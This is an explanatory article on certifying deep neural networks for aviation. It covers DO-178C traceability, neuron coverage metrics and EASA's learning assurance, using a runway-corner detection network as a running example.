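# Interpreting the Hidden Layers of Deep Networks, and What It Means for Certifying Them

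## Software certification and the hidden layers of a neural network

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a machine that people's lives depend on is safe enough to use. In civil aviation, these authorities include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They expect software developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement that calls for it.

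A deep neural network fits this expectation badly. Engineers choose its overall structure, but an automatic procedure called training sets its internal numbers, often many millions of them, by fitting them to examples. The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. The values they compute, called intermediate representations, result from training, and no engineer specified them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent. If they succeed, their findings might partly fill the role that written requirements play for ordinary software, though nobody yet knows to what extent. Aviation is a useful example because its rules on the matter are unusually exact.

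### What an authority approves

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. Aviation authorities approve a complete aircraft or engine, including its software, rather than the software by itself. When a manufacturer submits a new type, the authority first settles which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will satisfy them. Software standards are used in this second step. The main one is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together and completed in 2011. The FAA treats it as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one.

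The amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on what could happen if the software failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives a tolerable probability for each. DO-178C assigns software an assurance level from A to E based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and that level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

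| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
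| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | no limit | 0 |

Rushby derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ from an example fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to happen in the life of the type, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure produce a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is estimated to be.

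The last two columns of the table fit together less neatly than they appear to. A failure condition has a tolerated rate, but the objectives all concern correctness (reviews, analyses, tests against requirements), and a higher level just means more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum that has received little attention. A developer at level A collects a great deal of evidence that the software is correct, rather than measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for it.

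In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA (2024) set out first guidance for machine-learning components. The agency will initially accept supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, only where the learned part of the system contains no item at level A or B, the two highest assurance levels.

### From requirement to code

DO-178C development turns system requirements into code in several steps. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it descends close to the ground with the landing gear up. Engineers allocate part of this system requirement to software and write a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this case, it must raise the warning within one second once height falls below 500 feet with the gear not down. They then refine this into low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write the code without further information.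 Here, the software must read the height every 100 milliseconds and set the warning flag after three consecutive readings below 500 if the gear signal is false. The resulting code is a few lines long, and a reviewer can check each line against the requirement it implements.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) reproduces the section list of DO-178C, which follows the same order: requirements, design, coding and integration. Verification, configuration management and quality assurance accompany these steps. Throughout, developers maintain traceability by documenting links in both directions between requirements, code and tests.

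Engineers derive tests from the requirements, but they measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, the tests must meet a demanding criterion for exercising the program's branches and conditions. Rushby points out that besides forcing thorough testing, the criterion forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests written from vague requirements could never reach every branch. Code that the tests don't reach may be code that no requirement calls for, which is how unintended functions get into a program.

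A network breaks this chain somewhere below the high-level requirement, because nobody can link particular learned numbers to particular sentences.

### Why passing tests is not enough

A network's good performance on enough test images does not remove the need for the chain. Under DO-178C, verification of software in general is not simply testing, and testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, as paraphrased in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik et al., 2026).

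Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take on the order of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one test rig. Testing every input is even less realistic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of distinct images has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera would produce, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

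Conventional software has the same problem in principle, but its developers can at least read the code and argue that inputs between two tested values will take the same branch. Developers of a learned component can't make that argument. Valentin and colleagues observe that test results alone do not readily distinguish a model with a mechanism that generalises from one that relies on a spurious correlation. A network might place runway corners correctly on every test image by using a texture peculiar to the image source, and it would get the same score as a network that used the runway's edges.

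### A network that finds runway corners

A landing aid with a camera in the aircraft's nose illustrates these demands. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual pipeline. One stage finds the runway and crops the image around it, a second locates features such as the runway's four corners, and a third calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from those features. Errors in each stage carry into the next. The corners are a common choice of feature; *LARD* (2023), a public dataset of landing images, records the runway's position as their pixel coordinates.

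The example concerns the second stage, which must meet this requirement: *for every image taken within the stated operating conditions, the network shall report each of the four runway corners no more than two pixels from its true position.* This requirement is illustrative and does not come from a certification document. A real one would probably allow a small rate of misses.

The two pixels do have a basis. On approach the camera may be several kilometres from the runway, which can then be less than ten pixels wide in the image. For a typical approach and camera, according to Valentin and colleagues, errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated pose by hundreds of metres, above all along the direction of flight. A rough calculation shows why. For a simple camera the distance is

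$$d = \frac{fW}{w}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the true width of the runway and $w$ its width in the image. Let the runway be 3,000 metres away and ten pixels wide. If one corner is off by two pixels so that $w$ becomes 12, the estimate drops to 2,500 metres; if $w$ becomes 8, it rises to 3,750. A full calculation uses all four corners and gives other numbers, but it has the same weakness, since a large distance hangs on a small difference between pixel positions. Two pixels is therefore not a line below which errors are harmless. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derive probabilistic bounds on the pose error and study how these vary with pixel uncertainty and with distance from the runway.

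The "stated operating conditions" are those under which a learned component is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain, or ODD. For the runway network, the ODD might cover distances from one to six kilometres, a normal glide path, daylight and some minimum visibility. Aviation has long specified conditions of use, as *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) notes, but for a learned function the conditions also determine which data the developer has to collect. EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says developers had no further guidance on how to write down the two domains, and introduces a tabular language for doing so.

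An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which the network must work but doesn't describe what a runway looks like in them. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone could describe, in text or even in a model, how a runway looks in every light and weather. Developers instead use very large numbers of images, and must then show that the images represent the ODD well enough.

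### What happens inside the network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix $W$, adds a second list $b$, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, if a layer with two units receives the inputs 2 and 1, the first unit might multiply them by 1 and −3 and add 0.5, which gives −0.5, so it outputs 0. If the second unit multiplies both inputs by 1 and adds nothing, it outputs 3, and the layer's output is (0, 3). Without the nonlinearity, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one.

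The entries of $W$ and $b$ are the network's weights. The outputs $h$ are its activations, which make up an intermediate representation, and each coordinate of $h$ belongs to one unit, or neuron. In an installed system the weights stay the same from flight to flight, like program code, while the activations change with every image. An engineer can read the weights of the runway network to learn which sums it will compute, but not what the results mean when a particular runway comes into view.

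Training sets the weights. In supervised learning the developer supplies images together with the correct corner positions. A loss function measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones, and the training algorithm changes every weight $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, over and over:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss. Valentin and colleagues trained a network for this task with a loss that grows with the square of the error up to about eight pixels and linearly beyond that, so that images with a half-hidden runway would not dominate the loss. Like most such losses, it compares only the network's final answers with the correct ones. A pattern of activations in a hidden layer survives training if it helps lower the loss, whether or not a person could name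 it.

Training can also go wrong in ways that have no parallel in hand-written code. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of error. Approximation error occurs when no setting of the weights gives the right function. Estimation error occurs because the training images are only a sample. Optimisation error occurs when the algorithm settles on a poorer solution than the data allow.

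Much of the training may also take place before the task exists. Valentin and colleagues started from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network already trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and adjusted its weights only slightly using runway images. Many of the internal patterns in such a network therefore predate the requirement they are supposed to serve.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a map of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps. Deeper in the network, each value summarises a larger region of the image. Convolutional networks usually end by pooling, which merges the values from all positions. Pooling discards location, which does little harm when the task is to tell whether a runway is present, but networks that must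 find the runway's corners use a different final stage.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. The network of Valentin and colleagues divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, with 384 numbers per patch. Every layer mixes information between patches (an operation called attention) and then transforms each list separately. The final layer therefore still holds 256 lists of 384 numbers, or about 98,000 activations per image. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) uses a larger version, with 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per patch and about 304 million weights, to estimate the pose of a drone.

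Each list stays tied to its patch, so the runway network can recover positions. For each corner, its last stage scores every patch and averages the patch centres, weighted by score. The precision has to come from the activations, because a patch is seven times as wide as the tolerance and picking the right one would not be enough.

Most of the 384 numbers do not individually represent a property such as threshold markings or haze. This is partly because a network can encode more properties than it has units by letting their encodings overlap, which researchers call superposition.

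### Certified, qualified, certifiably robust

Writers on machine learning in aviation use the word "certification" in different ways. Vidot and colleagues divide avionics engineering into functions, the systems that perform them, and the hardware and software items inside those systems. They note that the correct term for showing that an item conforms to standards is "qualification". EASA adds a level for machine learning between system and item, the AI/ML constituent, which combines the item containing the trained model with the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output. In these terms, an authority would certify an aircraft that carries the landing aid, and the developer would have to qualify the software item that contains the runway network. Delseny and colleagues, writing for the aeronautics, railway and automotive industries, instead use "certification"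 in a broad sense that need not involve an outside authority.

Machine-learning researchers mean something else again by "certified robustness": a mathematical proof about how a network behaves near a given input. For the runway network $f$ and an image $x$, such a proof might establish that

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le 2 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the reported corners move by at most two pixels. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses "certified" in a related sense, to mean a mathematical guarantee, and no authority takes part in either case. The 2023 guarantee relies on a geometric model in which the runway is a pair of border lines and every camera pixel is either 0 or 1.

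A robustness proof does not establish the runway requirement either. It covers only the neighbourhood of one image, whereas the requirement covers the whole ODD. It also shows that the network's answers are close to each other, not that they are correct. A network that places a runway corner ten pixels from its real position for every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original passes the robustness test but fails the requirement.

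## Traceability: why a network's parts cannot be matched to requirements

Traceability is made up of links called traces, which are usually simple. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* how an engineer looks up the requirement that a function implements and types its number in a comment above the function. The comment proves nothing by itself, but the engineer has to think about why the code exists in order to write it.

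Developers keep these links in both directions because each direction exposes a different mistake. If no code links to a requirement, the team has probably forgotten to implement it. If a piece of code links to no requirement, it may be useless or add a function that nobody asked for.

Take the landing-gear warning again. Its low-level requirement, here numbered LLR-42, might lead to this code:

```
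/* [LLR-42]  Runs every 100 ms */
if (height_ft < 500 && !gear_down) {
    low_count = low_count + 1;
} else {
    low_count = 0;
}
warning = (low_count >= 3);
```

Every line serves the tagged requirement, and a reviewer can explain how. Without the `else` branch, for example, three low readings spread over an hour would set off the warning. Suppose the reviewer also finds an untagged line, perhaps copied from another aircraft's code, that switches the warning off above 250 knots. Because the tag is missing, the reviewer asks about the line, and the team either deletes it or writes a requirement for it.

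By comparison, one weight of the runway network might sit in the sixth layer, have the value −0.0312, and connect the 17th number in a patch's list to the 203rd number in the next. It could be tagged only with the two-pixel requirement on the whole network, and so could the other 147,455 weights in the same 384-by-384 matrix. Because the tag fits every weight equally well, an engineer cannot use it to find one that doesn't belong. The engineer could also set the weight to zero and watch the output, but the corners would probably shift by a small fraction of a pixel, differently in each image, and no requirement covers such a shift.

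### The argument

Writers on certification draw a general conclusion from cases like this one. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A requirement must justify every part of the software.
2. The working parts of a network are values that training produced.
3. For the tasks on which engineers use networks, nobody can write low-level requirements.
4. Therefore nobody can justify the parts.

Vidot and colleagues write that in aviation, nobody can establish the relationship between an item's requirements and its learned parameters, so a developer can't use traces to show that the implementation is complete. They suggest that explainable AI might provide some of the missing confidence where safety is highly critical.

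A committee with members from companies, authorities and universities reached a similar view. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set it up in 2019 to work on machine learning, and it published a statement of concerns in April 2021. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, summarizes the statement as three contrasts between conventional and machine-learning development. Conventional engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine-learning developers work from data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but they can't directly understand the design of a learned model. Source code can be traced to functional requirements, but the low-level design that a machine develops can't be traced directly to functional needs. This wording allows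 for an indirect link, though the slides don't describe one.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements are impossible to write because, if engineers could break a function down that far, they could also program the pieces by hand. Engineers turn to a network because such attempts have failed. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of human engineering and arrived at more useful decompositions during training. The difficulty therefore comes from the task rather than from networks as such. If a developer trained a network to reproduce an existing table of values, the table would be a perfectly detailed specification.

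### Do all parts need their own requirement?

DO-178C allows exceptions. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that developers need not trace the software architecture back to the high-level requirements, because the architecture is a design decision, and that some low-level requirements also come from design decisions. In effect, then, every part should have either a requirement or a recorded decision behind it.

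Developers can also meet the demand to the letter by treating the weights as data. As Aravantinos and Diehl note, training changes only values in memory, not code. For the hand-written code that uses those values, "Multiply the input by the matrix, add the second list, replace negative results with zero" is a complete low-level requirement, and a programmer can implement it in a few traceable lines.

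Aircraft software relied on data long before machine learning. Vidot and colleagues mention databases and configuration files, though they don't ask whether anyone traced the contents entry by entry. In a made-up example, a table corrects the measured airspeed, with 20 speeds along one side and 20 angles of attack along the other. No engineer would write a separate requirement for each of the 400 entries, because it would be enough to require that every entry match the flight-test measurement at its grid point within some tolerance. In that sense, older parameter data already lacked part-by-part requirements, and a critic who insists on them for networks is asking for more than engineers ever had.

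But each entry in the table corresponds to a physical condition, such as 140 knots and six degrees, so a reviewer can derive a specific requirement for it from the general one and check it without looking at any other entry. If the software interpolates between grid points, a wrong entry in the interior of the table affects only four of its 361 cells. A weight's position (layer six, row 203, column 17) refers only to other parts of the network. Because the network applies the same matrix to all 256 patches, a wrong weight can also disturb its answer for every image. Calling the weights data is legitimate, but it moves nearly the whole function into a file that no reviewer can check entry by entry.

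### Which parts, and which requirements?

The argument also depends on treating individual weights as the network's parts. Engineers choose some of a network's structure and can justify those choices in the ordinary way. For example, the runway network's last stage preserves positions because they are part of the requirement. Units, groups of units and directions in activation space lie between the structure engineers choose and the single weight. Some of these might match something an engineer can name even if no single weight does.

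Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could in principle produce these links, but they rejected the idea because nobody could yet interpret the role of a particular neuron. A reviewer would therefore understand neither the weight nor its connection to the examples. Writing in 2018, they added "at least as of today". Their objection depends on the state of interpretability research, unlike the point about tasks that resist decomposition.

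That point depends on DO-178C's strict definition of low-level requirements. Nobody can describe runways fully enough to write code from the description, but an engineer can write a partial description, such as that a runway has two long edges that converge with distance and a threshold with painted bars. Engineers might use such statements to check what a hidden layer represents.

DO-178C doesn't fix the order of work either. A team may write the code first and the traces last, as long as the final set of documents is coherent. So if researchers could identify how a trained network had broken down its task, a developer might write the intermediate requirements afterwards. But a requirement copied from what the network does will always match the network, so the check risks being circular. Someone would have to show separately that the requirement follows from the task, for instance that a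 network which finds corners by the painted bars still locates them to within two pixels when the paint has worn away.

The argument is still sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its last line states. For tasks that nobody can decompose, it rules out tracing learned values to low-level requirements in the strict sense. Other kinds of justification remain possible, and Aravantinos and Diehl proposed one.

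### Tracing the data instead

Low-level requirements, together with the software architecture, give a programmer everything needed to write the code. For a network, a training framework takes the programmer's place, and it needs a training dataset, a network architecture and a learning configuration. The configuration includes the loss function, the learning rate, the random seeds, and the versions of the software and hardware used for training. Together, the dataset, architecture and configuration should determine the trained network uniquely. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore use these three items in place of low-level requirements. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the runway network.

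| Conventional item | Replacement | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Unchanged | Corners within two pixels |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture, learning configuration | Labelled landing images; 16-by-16 patch grid; loss, step size, seeds |
| Source code | Hand-written inference architecture, plus generated weight values | Code for the layers, plus a file of weights |
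| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets | Landing images kept out of training |
| Low-level tests | None | None |

Nobody should expect a network to pass all its high-level tests, they add, because the functions people give to networks don't allow perfection.

The dataset now needs links to the high-level requirements, but simple links are worthless. If a car's software is required to recognise obstacles in an urban context, every image in the dataset is urban and gets the same tag. The runway weight had the same problem. Aravantinos and Diehl solve it with a new document, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into components such as "one-way street" and "roundabout". Each image links to a component, and each component links to the requirement.

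For the runway network, such a model might divide the distance from one to six kilometres into five bands and combine these with three kinds of daylight and two grades of visibility. That makes 30 cells, with an average of 400 images each if there are 12,000 training images. A cell with only three images, perhaps of a distant runway in low sun and poor visibility, would show a gap in the data. A cell with 4,000 would be too coarse to explain why any particular image is there, and the engineers would split it. They may need to divide the labels in the same way, so that corners appear in every part of the image where they could appear in service. According to the paper, engineers often can't choose the right level of detail until they have at least some of the data, which is unusual for a requirement.

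The scheme uses a different kind of link for architecture and configuration. Engineers mostly find these by trial and error, so the only honest reason for a choice is that it performed better than the previous one. Under the scheme, engineers record each version with its predecessor and the predecessor's score on a single agreed metric. A developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl discuss countermeasures, such as an approved catalogue of simple starting networks and a limit of one added layer per step, but they admit that these might be too restrictive in practice.

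SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference, rejected the paper, and an appendix to the paper includes the anonymous reviews. One reviewer liked the record of versions but objected that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill its HLR". Another found the model hard to distinguish from existing descriptions of operating conditions.

The first objection is fair, but it does not apply equally to the two uses of traces to code, which are finding missing functions and finding unwanted ones. Data links do help to find a missing function, because an empty cell for low sun reveals a forgotten situation, much as an untagged requirement does. They help much less with an unwanted function. A reviewer who reads a line of code can see what it will do, but an image contains much more than the feature it was chosen for. An engineer may add a picture because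 it shows a runway at five kilometres in haze, and the network may learn to rely on a compression artefact in the sky. Every image can be correctly linked to a requirement while the network still learns something nobody wanted. Vidot and colleagues similarly point out that the learning phase can introduce behaviour that the usual development activities neither measure nor prevent.

Pretraining weakens the scheme further. Aravantinos and Diehl list reusing a network that somebody else trained on other data as an open problem, because the earlier training has no connection to the final task. The runway network is an example, since its weights come mostly from training on general images, which a coverage model of landing approaches would not include.

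### Coverage as a check for unintended function

As a second defence against unwanted functions, DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. The criterion at level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The `if` line of the landing-gear code has two conditions, "height below 500" and "gear not down". Three tests satisfy MC/DC. In the first, both conditions are true and the counter rises. In each of the other two, only one condition is changed and the counter resets, so comparing each with the first test isolates the effect of one condition. If no requirement-based test could show that a condition affects the result, the developers would have to explain why that condition is in the code.

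Applied to a network's code, such measures are nearly useless. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and found that the inputs exercised 100 per cent of the lines of code every time. The code is the same short loop of multiplications whatever the image. They proposed to count neurons instead. For a set of test inputs $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

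$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the neuron's output, usually rescaled within its layer to lie between 0 and 1. By this measure, with a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34 per cent of a network, and they covered at most 1.5 per cent of the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

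A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the measure behaves. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units. Write $x_1, x_2$ for the inputs. The first layer computes

$$a_1 = 4x_1 + x_2, \quad a_2 = -2x_2, \quad a_3 = -x_1 + x_2$$

and the second computes

$$b_1 = 2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3, \quad b_2 = 3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3, \quad b_3 = -a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3$$

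with every negative result replaced by zero before it goes any further. Three inputs give these outputs:

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

At a threshold of zero, the input (0.1, 0) covers three of the six units, or 50 per cent. The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) together cover all six, so two tests can reach full neuron coverage while hardly testing the network. Sun and colleagues make the same complaint about larger networks, where a few training images can be enough for full coverage.

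A stricter criterion, sign-sign coverage, is modelled on MC/DC. A unit has a positive sign if its sum is zero or more, so that it passes the value on, and a negative sign if the sum is below zero. A pair of units in neighbouring layers is covered when switching from one test input to another changes the sign of both units but of no other unit in the earlier layer. This should give evidence that the earlier unit independently affects the later one.

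The example compares the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The sum at $a_1$ goes from 0.4 to −1, so its sign changes. The sums at $a_2$ (from 0 to 2) and $a_3$ (from −0.1 to −1) do not change sign. The sum at $b_1$ goes from 0.8 to −14, so its sign also changes. These two inputs therefore cover the pair $(a_1, b_1)$ under the definition.

However, the arithmetic doesn't support the causal reading. The sum at $b_1$ falls by 0.8 when $a_1$ drops out and by 14 when $a_2$ rises from 0 to 2. Had $a_1$ stayed at 0.4, the sum would still have changed sign, to −13.2. Had $a_2$ stayed at 0, the sum would have been exactly 0, which counts as positive, so the sign would not have changed. The criterion therefore credits $a_1$ with a sign change that $a_2$ caused. A unit can keep its sign while its value changes by any amount, whereas a condition in ordinary code has only a truth value to change. Sun and colleagues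 recognize this difference and define three companion criteria that also count changes in value, but the sign-sign criterion still gives credit for a dependence that isn't there.

Other refinements divide up each unit's output range. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that splits the interval between a unit's lowest and highest output on the training data into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach. The most thorough option would be to test every activation pattern, meaning every combination of units switched on and off. The lecture slides *testing DNN* match each pattern to one execution path of a program, equate covering all the patterns with formal verification, and put their number above $2^{10{,}000}$.

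### Whether coverage finds faults

Pei and colleagues supported their measure with some evidence that different inputs exercise different parts of a network. In a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46. Their tool searched for images that would make several similar networks disagree and would also raise coverage, and it found thousands of errors. One driving network steered correctly on a bend but turned towards the guardrail when the tool darkened the picture slightly.

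It is less clear that coverage was responsible. When Pei and colleagues switched on the coverage goal, the test images became more varied in all three trials, but the tool found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one trial). They reply, reasonably, that finding the same fault repeatedly raises a simple count, although they didn't count distinct faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They started with sets of 100 images and used two standard attack algorithms, which alter images slightly to make a network give wrong answers. They added a term to these algorithms that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly over a layer. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and checked whether the suites with higher coverage also caused errors more often. Of 64 correlations,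 two were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

They conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of defects, but that may be too strong. Most of the correlations were weak, and for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average across networks was between −0.08 and 0.10. The added term also competes with the attack in determining how the image changes, and average attack success fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its heaviest weighting. Some of the harm could come from this competition and have little to do with coverage. The experiment does show that coverage is a poor guide to how many misleading images a suite contains. Coverage also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. Before any alteration, the image sets covered an average of 86 per cent of neurons at a threshold of 0, and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

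A further experiment shows that a tester can increase coverage without testing better. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 images of digits, 30 of each, and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40 per cent, and the network then classified 45 per cent of the images as an 8, the digit that activates the most neurons to begin with. In images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, they also found driving scenes that had turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles. They argue that coverage would be a strange goal even if each neuron did detect one thing, because a single picture with a car and a stop sign would cover both detectors without testing the network on a car alone.

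*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that improving coverage did not improve robustness. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, coverage rose without a matching rise in quality, and the tool was less effective than an ordinary attack algorithm. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the earlier success of coverage-driven tools in finding faults probably came more from their search for adversarial images than from coverage.

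Supporters of structural coverage continue to work on it. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured six criteria on several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps aircraft taxi. They also built a tool that reports all six so that engineers can judge their tests and inspect a model's internals. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes surprise coverage, which is based on how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training data. Under this measure, a test suite should range from familiar inputs to strange ones. This is closer to checking the variety of the data than the parts of the network. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and still listed the link between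 structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

Harel-Canada and colleagues criticise neuron coverage but don't call it useless, and they cite evidence that code coverage isn't strongly correlated with finding faults either. Aviation still uses code coverage, partly because it reveals code that no requirement calls for. Experiments on fault-finding don't test whether coverage serves that purpose, so neuron coverage might in principle serve it even if it finds no faults.

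It could do so only if no image from the operating conditions ever activated some unit of the runway network. The engineers would then have found a part with no evident use there, and they could ask whether to remove it. For the units that do become active, coverage doesn't show what they are for. A covered line of code is linked to the specific, detailed requirement behind the test that reached it, but the test images for the runway network all come from a one-sentence requirement about two pixels. Those images could activate every unit even if no one had specified what any of them is for, just as two inputs covered all six units of the small network.

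## What regulators ask for in place of traceability

European regulators ask developers for learning assurance instead of asking them to trace learned weights to requirements. Learning assurance covers all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA keeps requirements for the system as a whole but accepts that the parts of a design that rely on learning need these other methods. The finished component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". It must also generalise, meaning it performs adequately on new data, and be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

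The phrase about performance means that the runway network, unlike the landing-gear code, can make some errors and still comply, as long as the developer stated beforehand how many are acceptable.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the left side going down from requirements to code and the right side going up from tests of small pieces to tests of the whole. EASA's process for learned components is shaped like a W because the developer builds and verifies the component twice, first as a trained model on development computers and then as the version that runs on the aircraft.

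For the runway network, the developer would first refine the two-pixel requirement into requirements for the learned component, define the operational design domain (ODD), and state what quality the data must have.

The next step is data management, in which the developer collects, labels and prepares images, divides them into separate training and test sets, and verifies the result. Label errors matter as much as network errors. If an annotator marks a corner 1.5 pixels from its true position, the network's prediction can be within two pixels of the label and still be 3.5 pixels from the true corner.

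The developer then plans the learning process, trains the model and verifies it on images kept out of training. EASA also has an objective on generalisation bounds, which limit how badly the network may do on images it has never seen. A simple statistical bound gives the idea. Let $p$ be the true probability of a miss, and suppose the network makes no misses on $n$ independent test images. The probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

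$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 test images, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than three images in 10,000. The claim holds only for images drawn in the same way as the test images. Frames from the same approach resemble each other, so 10,000 frames of video may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent images.

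During implementation, the developer converts the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Developers often round the weights to fewer digits so that a small processor can run the model fast enough, but rounding can change the model's outputs. The runway network locates a corner by averaging the centres of patches that lie 14 pixels apart, weighted by their scores. If two neighbouring patches share the score equally, the network places the corner midway between them. Rounding that shifts the shares to 60 and 40 per cent moves the corner by 1.4 pixels, which is most of the tolerance. The developer therefore verifies the inference model separately and then tests it with the rest of the system.

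Three further objectives, one each for data, learning and implementation, concern what EASA calls "verification of verification", a check that the verification was adequate. They always apply, even when a developer reuses a network that an authority has already approved.

Issue 2 also covers networks pretrained on other data, which Aravantinos and Diehl had left as an open problem. A developer who adapts such a network has to meet nearly all the same objectives for the new task. EASA assumes that early layers learn general features, such as edges and colours, while the last layers learn the specifics. It lets the developer take credit for existing explanations of the original network, but the value of that credit depends on how good those explanations are.

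### Explanations for developers, authorities and investigators

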